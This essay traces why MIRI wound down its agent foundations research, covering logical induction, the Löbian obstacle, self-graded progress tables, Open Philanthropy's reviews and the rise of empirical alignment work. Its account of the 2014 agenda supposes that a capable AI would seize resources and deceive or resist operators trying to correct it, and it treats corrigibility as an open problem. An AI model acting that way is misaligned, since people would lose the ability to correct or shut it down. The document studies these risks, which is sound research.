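# Why MIRI gave up agent foundations research: results, deadlines and the rise of empirical alignment work

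## What did MIRI work on, and what is an epistemic culture?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on what an agent is and how it should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. MIRI shifted its focus to a different kind of research in 2017. It put policy and public communication ahead of research in 2023 and parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. Over the same years, much of the wider field turned to experiments on large neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

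MIRI and this wider field both work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Designers can reward or program only what they can specify and check, so a system may satisfy the specification and still do something nobody wanted. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but MIRI worries about a system capable enough to stop people from correcting it.

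Agent foundations is a kind of conceptual alignment research, which advances mainly through definitions, proofs and thought experiments. A typical question concerns a program that can replace itself with a more capable version. The program cannot predict every move its replacement will make, because if it could, it would already be as capable. Researchers ask what the program would have to know about the replacement for the swap to be reasonable. They use logic and probability theory, because the difficulty is in defining "reasonable", and an experiment on an existing system would not settle that.

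Empirical alignment research advances mainly through experiments on trained AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a language model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. OpenAI measured the outcome and reported that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives this example in *What just happened?*, his critical history of alignment research.

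### From community building to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. After looking into the alignment problem, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation changed course around 2003. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave this history, along with dates for MIRI's later phases, in a strategy update of January 2024.

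| Years | Main focus | Work beside it |
|---|---|---|
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and with clear reasoning | Alignment, MIRI's declared problem since about 2003 |
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations | Helping the young alignment field outside MIRI to a good start |
| 2017–2020 | The 2017 programme, an engineering-heavy and largely undisclosed search for a more alignable way to build AI | Agent foundations |
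| December 2020–2022 | Regrouping and looking for a better plan | Agent foundations and the 2017 programme, both on a smaller scale; essays on MIRI's general outlook |
| From 2023 (announced January 2024) | Policy and communication | Research at a lower priority, with the agent foundations team until June 2024 |

Agent foundations work continued alongside the research programme MIRI began in 2017. MIRI describes the 2017 change as a shift in its "primary focus", and reports that the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though nobody tried to enlarge it. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" in it to keep it as the main effort. He was referring to the engineering programme. Agent foundations work continued at MIRI for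 another three and a half years, so its end needs a separate explanation.

### Why theory had to come first

In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Soares wrote the technical agenda that set out what MIRI's mathematicians were trying to do. Their starting point was that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A very capable system would therefore have reason to take resources that people also need, and reason to deceive or resist operators who tried to change it, whatever its goal was and without any human-like lust for power. To avoid this outcome, they argued, designers would have to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specify beneficial goals formally, and make sure that the agent helps its programmers to improve it, because the first version will contain mistakes. Six research topics followed from this:

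- Realistic world models: how an agent should learn about an environment that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: what it means for one action to be better than another when the agent's own reasoning is part of the world that it reasons about.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has had no time to prove or refute.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict in detail, as in the example of the self-replacing program.
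- Corrigibility: how to build an agent that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown.
- Value learning: how an agent could learn what to value, given that nobody can write a full description of it.

The first four topics concern reliability, which Fallenstein and Soares thought offered the largest number of questions that people could already work on.

Fallenstein and Soares argued for doing theory before building anything because a system that merely appears to meet the three challenges would not be good enough. It must also behave as intended in situations its programmers never imagined, and tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of. Trusting the system in other situations requires understanding why it behaves well, and in 2014 nobody had a theory that could provide that understanding. They claimed only that theoretical work would make aligned systems easier to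 design later.

Yudkowsky dramatised the argument in a 2018 dialogue about rockets. He imagined a world whose engineers have powerful flying machines but neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. The optimists propose to aim at the Moon and let the pilot steer. A mathematician from an institute much like MIRI answers that nobody knows, even in principle, where to point the rocket, and that she and her colleagues are still trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an idealised, airless Earth. A cannonball in orbit has no practical use, but someone who cannot explain that simple case is confused about something on which the real flight depends. Soares had used the same idea in 2015, when, according to Ngo, he described MIRI's research as a search for what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. MIRI calls such work deconfusion, by which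 it means making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense.

The analogy implies that the research is hard to judge while it is under way. Ngo notes that the MIRI-like character in the 2018 dialogue repeatedly warns against linking the institute's work directly to applications, so an outsider cannot ask for a partly finished application as proof of progress.

The other is that the argument depends on whether intelligence has simple laws at all, as planetary motion does. Readers argued over this in the comments on an earlier instalment of Ngo's history, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. A sceptic of agent foundations thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need absurd simplifications. Someone replied that physics looked just as hopeless before Newton, and life before Darwin, and that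 it is hard to tell whether a subject is messy or only seems so because we don't understand it. The reply shows that simple laws may exist but gives little idea of how likely they are, since its examples are all fields where somebody found such laws, and its writer allowed that not every field has gone that way. Another commenter pointed out that Aristotle's physics, despite its reputation, is a correct approximation for bodies moving through air or water near the Earth's surface. If alignment resembles that case, rules learned from experiments might work well enough within the range where people have tried them, but MIRI feared systems that would leave that range.

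### Epistemic cultures

Fallenstein and Soares would have counted a good definition of trust between an agent and its successor as a finding, but a laboratory that trains language models might not. Sociologists of science call this a difference in epistemic culture. As the term is used here, an epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a research community produces findings and decides what counts as one. It includes tools and methods, styles of reasoning, ways of establishing evidence, and the relation between theory and experiment. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists with molecular biologists after working among both as an anthropologist, and concluded that no single scientific method unites them.

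On her account, molecular biologists work by something like blind variation. They change a procedure, see whether it succeeds and keep what works. Particle physicists, by contrast, observe the world only through an enormous apparatus, so much of their work is studying the apparatus and their own calculations. Later scholars have drawn the strong conclusion from her comparison that a different machinery of research would have constructed different knowledge. For alignment, it is enough to make the milder claim that people who prove theorems about idealised agents and people who train models will produce different findings, and that each group may doubt that the other's findings bear on the problem.

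Gläser, Bielick and colleagues (2015), in *Research cultures as an explanatory factor*, argue that "culture" explains something only if the concept is narrow enough to pick out specific influences on what researchers do. Different cultures need not come into conflict. Heidler (2017), in *Epistemic Cultures in Conflict*, studied astronomers and particle physicists after the discovery of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, brought the two fields together. He found that conflict breaks out when two incompatible cultures suddenly come to depend on each other much more than before. They then fight over research strategy, styles of collaboration, the concepts behind their instruments, and how to win social legitimacy. Conceptual and empirical alignment researchers could ignore each other only as long as neither group needed the other.

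*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, is the main attempt to apply the idea to this field. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Its sources include effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation; longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future; and the study of existential risk. They also argue that community building and knowledge production sustain each other, and they trace this at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions. For example, a student might read a forum, take career advice from people on it, join a laboratory, and then write research that appears on the same forum.

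Their evidence is qualitative. Ahmed described how the work began in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She and her colleagues started in 2022, when the community was still fairly small though very well funded. They looked first at the careers site 80,000 Hours and at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. They also read research posted on forums without peer review. Ahmed mentioned interviews too, but at least some of them belong to a separate study. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) announced a talk by her on two collaborations, one about the epistemic culture of AI safety and the other about the working practices of alignment researchers. Such material supports the claim that recruitment and research reinforce each other, but it cannot show how strongly.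 A study based on 2022 funding will also cover the groups that were expanding that year better than a small institute with an undisclosed programme.

Ahmed and her colleagues' result is also hard to apply here because they describe a single culture that includes both MIRI and the empirical researchers. Both groups grew out of concern about existential risk, and they write on the same forums. To say that a rival culture beat agent foundations, one has to divide this community into those who work on proofs and those who run experiments. The division is reasonable because the two sides accept different things as findings, but Ahmed and her colleagues did not set out to establish it.

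### What competition would look like

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offer a way to check claims of "competition". They attribute change in science to movements, groups that organise for a limited time to advance a research programme that others in their field resist. MIRI knew the theory. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, interviewed Frickel for MIRI's website in July 2014, the year the technical agenda appeared. According to the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), a movement is more likely to arise when high-status figures are unhappy with the dominant trends in their field. It is more likely to succeed when it has resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, and places where it can meet potential recruits over a long period. Its members must also frame their ideas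 in ways that address the concerns of people already in the field.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary, but the ideas that win are those whose supporters build networks and alliances. This is a starting assumption of his theory, and the case studies do not prove it. Frickel said that case studies are not designed to produce general knowledge. Frickel and Gross's theory is more useful as a list of things to look at than as a law for predicting which ideas will win.

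Money comes first on that list, and *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, names it and opportunities to publish as the two fundamental resources. For MIRI, we can check whether grants and salaries that had supported conceptual work, or would have, went to experiments instead. A falling share of total funding would not show this, because empirical research could take nine-tenths of all new funding while MIRI's budget stayed intact. MIRI would then have lost prominence but not the money to continue.

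Recruitment is harder to interpret than funding. If agent foundations was losing, able newcomers should have chosen laboratories that train models over MIRI, and MIRI should have struggled to fill its positions. However, MIRI helped to set up a shared workspace for other organisations, including Redwood Research, which does empirical alignment work. It also often advised applicants to go to Redwood if they did not fit its own "far more unusual and constrained research niches", so applicants who took that advice were not recruits lost to a rival. According to the notes on Frickel and Gross, they too do not regard competition between movements as always zero-sum, though only a few positions in a field can attract attention at one time.

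Much of the field grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem. Conceptual and empirical researchers could therefore publish in the same forums, where no journal editor could exclude them. Any publishing advantage for experimenters would show up at machine learning conferences, whose referees know how to assess a trained model but may not know how to assess a theorem about idealised agents.

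The standard by which people judge progress is the least tangible of the four and perhaps the most important, because it influences the others. Human-feedback training shows how people can disagree about what counts as progress. Its developers saw the raters' preference for the smaller model as an advance in making systems do what people want. Ngo sees very little difference between the work and what a far-sighted person interested only in more capable AI would have done. Ahmed complained on the podcast that the field is so loosely defined that it is very hard to point to specific wins or measurable signs that systems have become safer, a complaint that applies to both kinds of research. If funders and newcomers judged every project by what it had shown on a real model, agent foundations would fail by that standard, however good its mathematics was.

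### Four explanations of the retreat

Agent foundations may simply have produced poor results. If so, we would expect MIRI's researchers to have said this about agent foundations in particular, and to have been disappointed regardless of how soon they expected powerful AI. We would also expect well-informed outsiders to have reached a similar conclusion, and people who left MIRI to have been slow to take up the same questions elsewhere. However, one commenter on Ngo's history objected that hardly anyone has seriously tried to find physics-like theories of intelligence, and that the effort is tiny next to what has gone into improving neural networks. Poor results from a small effort are weak evidence that the problem is insoluble, though they may still have been reason enough for one small organisation to stop.

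If MIRI's own organisation explains the retreat instead, research should have ended when its senior sponsors lost hope, even where colleagues disagreed, and similar work should have survived in places with other sponsors. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping results internal unless somebody decided to release them, and Soares's 2020 statement made the continuation of a research programme depend on whether he and Yudkowsky still had hope for it. Some colleagues did disagree. In a note to the 2024 update, one of them, Lisa, dissented from the new priorities and called research MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, though she wanted more of it to be empirical. The effects of secrecy could also look like defeat by a rival, since a group that publishes little gives recruits and funders little to admire. But the policy mainly affected the 2017 programme, and agent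 foundations researchers had published theorems, so secrecy can explain the fate of the mathematics only indirectly, through the reputation of the whole institute.

The research may also have been going tolerably well, but with no time left to finish it. In that case, MIRI would still have thought the questions worth answering but doubted that anyone could answer them before powerful AI arrived. We would expect its decisions to follow its timelines, meaning its estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds human ability in general, and we would expect it to turn to work that might delay powerful AI. MIRI's reasons in 2024 partly fit this explanation. It had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time unless policy gave the field more time. But in the same update, MIRI wrote that there had been not much progress "relative to what's required", at MIRI or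 elsewhere. What a project requires depends partly on its deadline, so this judgement probably expresses both disappointment with the results and alarm about how little time was left.

Finally, agent foundations may have lost out to a rival epistemic culture. Ngo dates a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic and empirical work to around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, entered the field. If so, MIRI should have lost money, recruits or standing before it decided to cut research, and conceptual work outside MIRI should have declined too. Researchers who gave up on agent foundations should have moved into experiments.

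The effects of the deadline and the rival culture are hard to separate because the success of large neural networks contributed to both. Large models led people at MIRI to believe that little time remained, gave experimenters something to study, and gave companies a reason to hire those experimenters. Both explanations therefore predict that MIRI would retreat at about the same time, but they predict different next steps. If MIRI was in a hurry, it would have tried to gain more time, at least through policy work. If it had adopted the empirical culture, it would have started training models. A shortage of money or recruits could have led to either, so MIRI's change of direction has to be considered alongside its finances and hiring.

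## What did agent foundations research produce, and how was it judged?

The best-known results of agent foundations research concern two topics on MIRI's 2014 agenda. On logical uncertainty, MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims but is far too slow for practical use. On Vingean reflection, they found that a theorem of logic blocks the most obvious way for an agent to trust its successor.

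### Logical induction

Probability theory deals well with uncertainty about the physical world but badly with uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who has not seen how a coin landed can assign 50% to heads, then look and revise. But if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact is implied by any other arithmetical truth, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a claim must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

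In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues offered what they called a partial solution. They treated probabilities as prices on a stock market. Every sentence in a formal mathematical language has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. Each day the prices change, and a slow theorem-prover adds newly proven sentences to a list. The aim is for prices to approach the truth long before the theorem-prover proves or disproves the sentences.

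In this scheme, a trader is a program that looks at the prices up to the current day and decides how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficient traders, whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Because a share's worth is unknown while the truth of its sentence is unknown, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares, together with the cash it has spent or received, in every way that the theorem-prover's list has not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so its possible winnings are unlimited while it risks only a fixed sum. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

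A market that always asks 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" fails, because a trader can buy one share every day. If the theorem-prover finds the proof on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars. Every share the trader buys after that costs 50 cents and is immediately worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A logical inductor must come to assign about 10% to claims of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for positions so distant that nobody can compute the digit before having to name a price. The digits of pi look random, and about one in ten is a 7, so a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true is worth about 10 cents on average. If the price for each claim were 50 cents, a trader could sell shares and keep an average of 40 cents on each. Until the digit is known, the worst case is that the claim is true, so a trader that kept selling without waiting could run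 up unlimited possible losses. If it stakes only part of its money and lets old bets settle before making new ones, its losses are limited and its gains are not. If the price were 4 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. Only a price that settles towards 10 cents leaves nothing to exploit. Once the theorem-prover has worked out a digit, the price of that claim moves to a dollar or to nothing.

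The example assumes that no efficient method predicts the digits. If 7s were more common at positions of some recognisable kind, a trader that knew this would profit until the prices reflected it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, gives the general intuition that whenever prices ignore a pattern that an efficient method can detect, a trader can profit from the mistake, so a logical inductor has to learn the pattern. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves each single case, but may take centuries. A logical inductor eventually gives a probability near 100% to each new case without waiting for the run to end. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas to start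 trusting the next one.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day their algorithm draws more programs from a list that includes every efficient trader, caps what each can lose, and merges them into one large trader in which later entries carry less weight. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. If any single trader could exploit those prices, the merged trader could too, so the search rules this out. Such prices might not exist if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above would trade, and profit, at every price. The algorithm therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that between a price at which a trader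 buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

The result is attractive because so much follows from one condition. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, that a computer can calculate its probabilities and that no efficient betting scheme can exploit them. Ten others followed, including long-run consistency, good calibration and accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

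The algorithm is no use in practice, however, because every day it has to run a longer list of arbitrary programs and search for prices that defeat all of them together. Garrabrant and colleagues gave no running time, because it depends on the order in which the traders and candidate prices are listed, and they had chosen their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They described the result as interesting in theory but impractical.

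Faster code would not remove the problem. "Logical Induction" proves that no computable formula can give the time by which a logical inductor will become confident of a given theorem. With such a formula, one could find out whether any sentence has a proof by waiting until that time and checking the sentence's price, but no general method can determine whether a sentence has a proof. The criterion also concerns only the long run. One could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, so the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day. The algorithm does not choose what to think about either, as an agent making a decision would have to.

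### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a successor, in the case where trust means proof. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, describes an agent that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on.

Suppose an agent has a goal G and reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic and statements about computer programs. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G. It is considering whether to build a successor with the same rule and theory.

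1. The agent has to prove that building the successor achieves G. It cannot list the successor's future actions, since the successor will be more capable, so it has to reason about an arbitrary action b.
2. The agent knows the successor's program. It can therefore prove that the successor will take action b only if there is a proof in T that b achieves G.
3. The agent now needs to get from "T proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". The step looks harmless, because anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that whatever T proves is true.
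4. The agent can use only T. So T itself would have to prove the sentence "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G".
5. Löb's theorem stands in the way. For any sentence φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The agent can therefore take the harmless-looking step only for actions that T already proves to be good. It cannot rely on the successor's proofs without first finding each one itself, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

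In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a theory T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. His theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when T is consistent with φ being false, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. T therefore contradicts the assumption that φ is false, which means that T proves φ.

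An agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that relies on a weaker theory, because a strong theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. That successor must then use a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation loses some reasoning power. This makes the approach unsuitable for an agent meant to improve itself many times.

Some readers thought the obstacle was unimportant. One critic proposed that the agent should demand a proof of safety for every change to itself, and expected the only drawback to be that it would reject some changes that are safe but not provably so. A defender of the research replied that the research had started from this proposal, and that the difficulty had nothing to do with rejecting safe changes. Another exchange was about whether reasoning short of proof would be enough. If an agent changes itself a billion times and each change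 has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, it should expect about a thousand corruptions. Someone who thinks an AI will rewrite itself that often has reason to want something close to proof. The argument is much weaker for a system that engineers retrain a few times a year and test in between.

Logical induction offers a partial substitute for proof. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor trusts its own future probabilities, in that it rates a claim as likely on the assumption that it will later do so. But this result covers trust in later beliefs, while the 2013 problem concerns a successor that acts. In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem while working on something else. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he was not putting much time into papers.

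### Other results

Most of the remaining results are frameworks for describing agents. MIRI's researchers produced some of the main ones after 2017, alongside the engineering programme.

- Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, advises an agent to choose as though it were fixing the output of the mathematical function that its decision process computes, wherever else that function is running. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself should then cooperate, since the copy will do the same.
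- In "Embedded Agency" (2018), Abram Demski and Garrabrant reorganised the whole research agenda around the fact that a real agent is a part of the world it reasons about and is smaller than that world. One consequence is that its own parts may end up working at cross purposes.
- Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant introduced in 2020, describe a situation by a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each way the environment might be, and the resulting world in each cell. One can draw up several such tables for the same world, so researchers can study where the agent ends and its environment begins without assuming an answer.
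- Finite factored sets, Garrabrant's work of 2021, represent a set of possibilities as combinations of independent factors and use them to work out which facts come before which in time. They offer an alternative to the causal diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed.
- Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy began to develop with Alexander Appel around 2020, is for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Such an agent works with sets of probability distributions and prefers the plan that does best in the worst case that a set allows.

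### The problems that stayed open

MIRI predicted its own progress each year and graded the outcome afterwards. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives both sets of numbers for the categories it had been using, which closely follow the 2014 agenda. "Error tolerance" covers corrigibility, and "naturalised induction" is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. A score of 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. In each cell, the prediction comes before the grade.

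| Problem area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Prediction for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 2, then 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, then 3 | 1, then 4 | 1, then 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3, then 1 | 3, then 1 | 1, then 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1, then 1 | 3, then 2 | 1, then 1 | 1 |

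Soares and Garrabrant did the grading, so the numbers are self-assessments. They measure a year's most important result, not how much of a problem remains. They count work MIRI had not yet written up but leave out work it did not expect to publish soon. MIRI also warned that the broader categories it adopted in 2018 made its forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the new categories merged areas where it had expected too much with an area where it had expected too little.

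The grades differ sharply between areas. Progress was good on how an ideal agent should reason and how it could trust a successor, but poor on how to build an agent that accepts correction and how to give an agent the right values. In both 2015 and 2016, MIRI had expected modest progress on correction and got the lowest grade. Correction and values were the areas closest to the purpose of the research, and also the ones that interested other researchers. Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, noted in 2017 that researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on both.

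The areas with better grades were far from finished. MIRI's list of central problems in 2018 still included how an agent should evaluate actions it will not take, how it should coordinate with other agents and resist extortion, and how it should keep its goals when its picture of the world changes. Logical induction had shown what reasonable probabilities would look like under logical uncertainty, but had left open how an agent with limited time could compute and use them.

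### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged a review of MIRI's research to help decide whether it deserved a large grant. The review covered five results that MIRI considered its best from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to judge what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that might have involved Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of its own advisers.

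The papers had two groups of reviewers. The first was four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, the last two of whom later co-founded the AI company Anthropic with others. Two advisers reviewed each of the four papers. The second group was seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not written up the fifth result, logical induction, and had asked to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole. The advisers and the staff responsible for the grant then discussed their impressions for a day.

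Open Philanthropy asked whether the research was relevant and how much progress it had made. On progress, most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks mathematical proofs and reasons about its own proofs, a problem related to the Löbian obstacle. Its reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers suggested that the five results together were about what one could expect from an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. MIRI, by contrast, gave its work on logical uncertainty the highest mark in both 2015 and 2016. Logical induction, which no outside academic had seen, probably explains the 2016 mark but cannot explain the 2015 one.

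MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. They were not impressed, and if MIRI was right, their bad reviews are weak evidence about the quality of its work. The defence is awkward, though, because it implies that anyone who had not had that discussion could not tell good work from bad. MIRI staff also objected that Open Philanthropy had left out the one paper they had written for academic readers, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, on how players who learn about one another can all start from hypotheses that include the truth. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016), the paper resolved a longstanding open problem in game theory. The institute, an Oxford research centre, counted one of the paper's three authors among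 its associates, so this praise was not independent either.

The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgement of relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's research could have significant value. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. It declined to fund the expansion MIRI hoped for but made a smaller grant, partly because it thought its own evaluation might be wrong.

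### Dewey's critique and the second grant

In 2017 Dewey explained at length his own view of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of the agenda that covers world models, logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection. His version of the case for it resembled the 2014 argument for doing theory first, but stressed that even small design mistakes could be catastrophic in a system too powerful for people to intervene. He compared the research to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

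Dewey agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, for most or all of the reasons it gave. He mainly doubted whether a better theory would apply to the systems that engineers would actually build. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run, is very close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted. Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a theory to fix or avoid a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

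He also expected a promising theory to attract more AI researchers. He thought MIRI's isolation from universities and its unusual way of writing only partly explained the lack of interest. The 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, which hostile or confused readers would not have done. MIRI's decision theory made him less certain, because he was fairly sure it was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up. However, he knew philosophers who had studied it seriously and thought well of it, and the rest of the agenda had no equivalent supporters.

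Because of these doubts, Dewey gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, if it matured while others did little. He then halved that estimate because he saw a more promising approach. Developers could train systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve, and those systems could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. This was close to what researchers already knew how to do. These figures are one person's estimates, and Dewey expected some of his arguments to be wrong. He still wanted some of the research to continue, since few others would fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

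Soares replied that basic theory helps engineers choose tools that fit a problem. Bayesian probability had done this for machine learning, and a good account of logical uncertainty might do the same. He worried more about early design choices that look minor and are hard to undo than about single flaws, which he did not expect would usually end in disaster. One such choice was the C programming language's use of a special character to mark the end of a piece of text, which has caused security holes for decades.

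Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy made a larger, three-year grant. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives as the first reason a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an exceptional endorsement. Although most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, it had become more confident that the research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert could justify that conclusion, but a single review is weak evidence of how the field as a whole would have received the result.

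### Did the reviewers reject the results or the standard?

MIRI judged its results by deconfusion, meaning whether they helped people think clearly about something that had confused them. In MIRI's 2018 research update, Soares used infinity as an example. At ten he could think only nonsense about it, as could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He judged logical induction the same way. A few years earlier, he and his colleagues could not write down any theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. That progress excited him more than any algorithm or theorem in the logical induction paper, and he did not expect machine learning researchers to use the result.

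In the same update he conceded that, for the moment, people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. Although he was introducing the 2017 programme, he was describing how MIRI valued research results in general. He added that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated, and that he knew of no place in AI to publish a paper whose message is that its authors are now a little less confused.

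The 2016 reviewers judged MIRI's papers by their difficulty and originality, as academic referees do, but work aimed at deconfusion need not be difficult or original. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that logical induction contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and that without the concept of deconfusion she would find most of MIRI's efforts inane. A referee could therefore be right about a paper and still miss what MIRI valued in it. The review is good evidence that the papers did not impress competent computer scientists, but much weaker evidence about whether MIRI's researchers understood agents better than before.

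The judgement of relevance depended more on a forecast about AI. The advisers expected that deep learning might well lead to powerful systems that theorems about ideal reasoners would not describe. Open Philanthropy also thought that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced systems, so it worried that MIRI had little hands-on experience of machine learning. MIRI did not share this view of how to do safety research.

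Dewey came closest to judging the research on its own terms. He accepted that the confusions were real, and mostly argued against the hope that a complete set of axioms would describe a working AI system. In 2018 MIRI made a weaker claim, that designers who understood the ideal case would think more clearly about the real one. AIXI's lack of applications is only weak evidence against that claim. The shortage of supporters is stronger evidence, since clearer concepts ought to attract people who work on the same problems.

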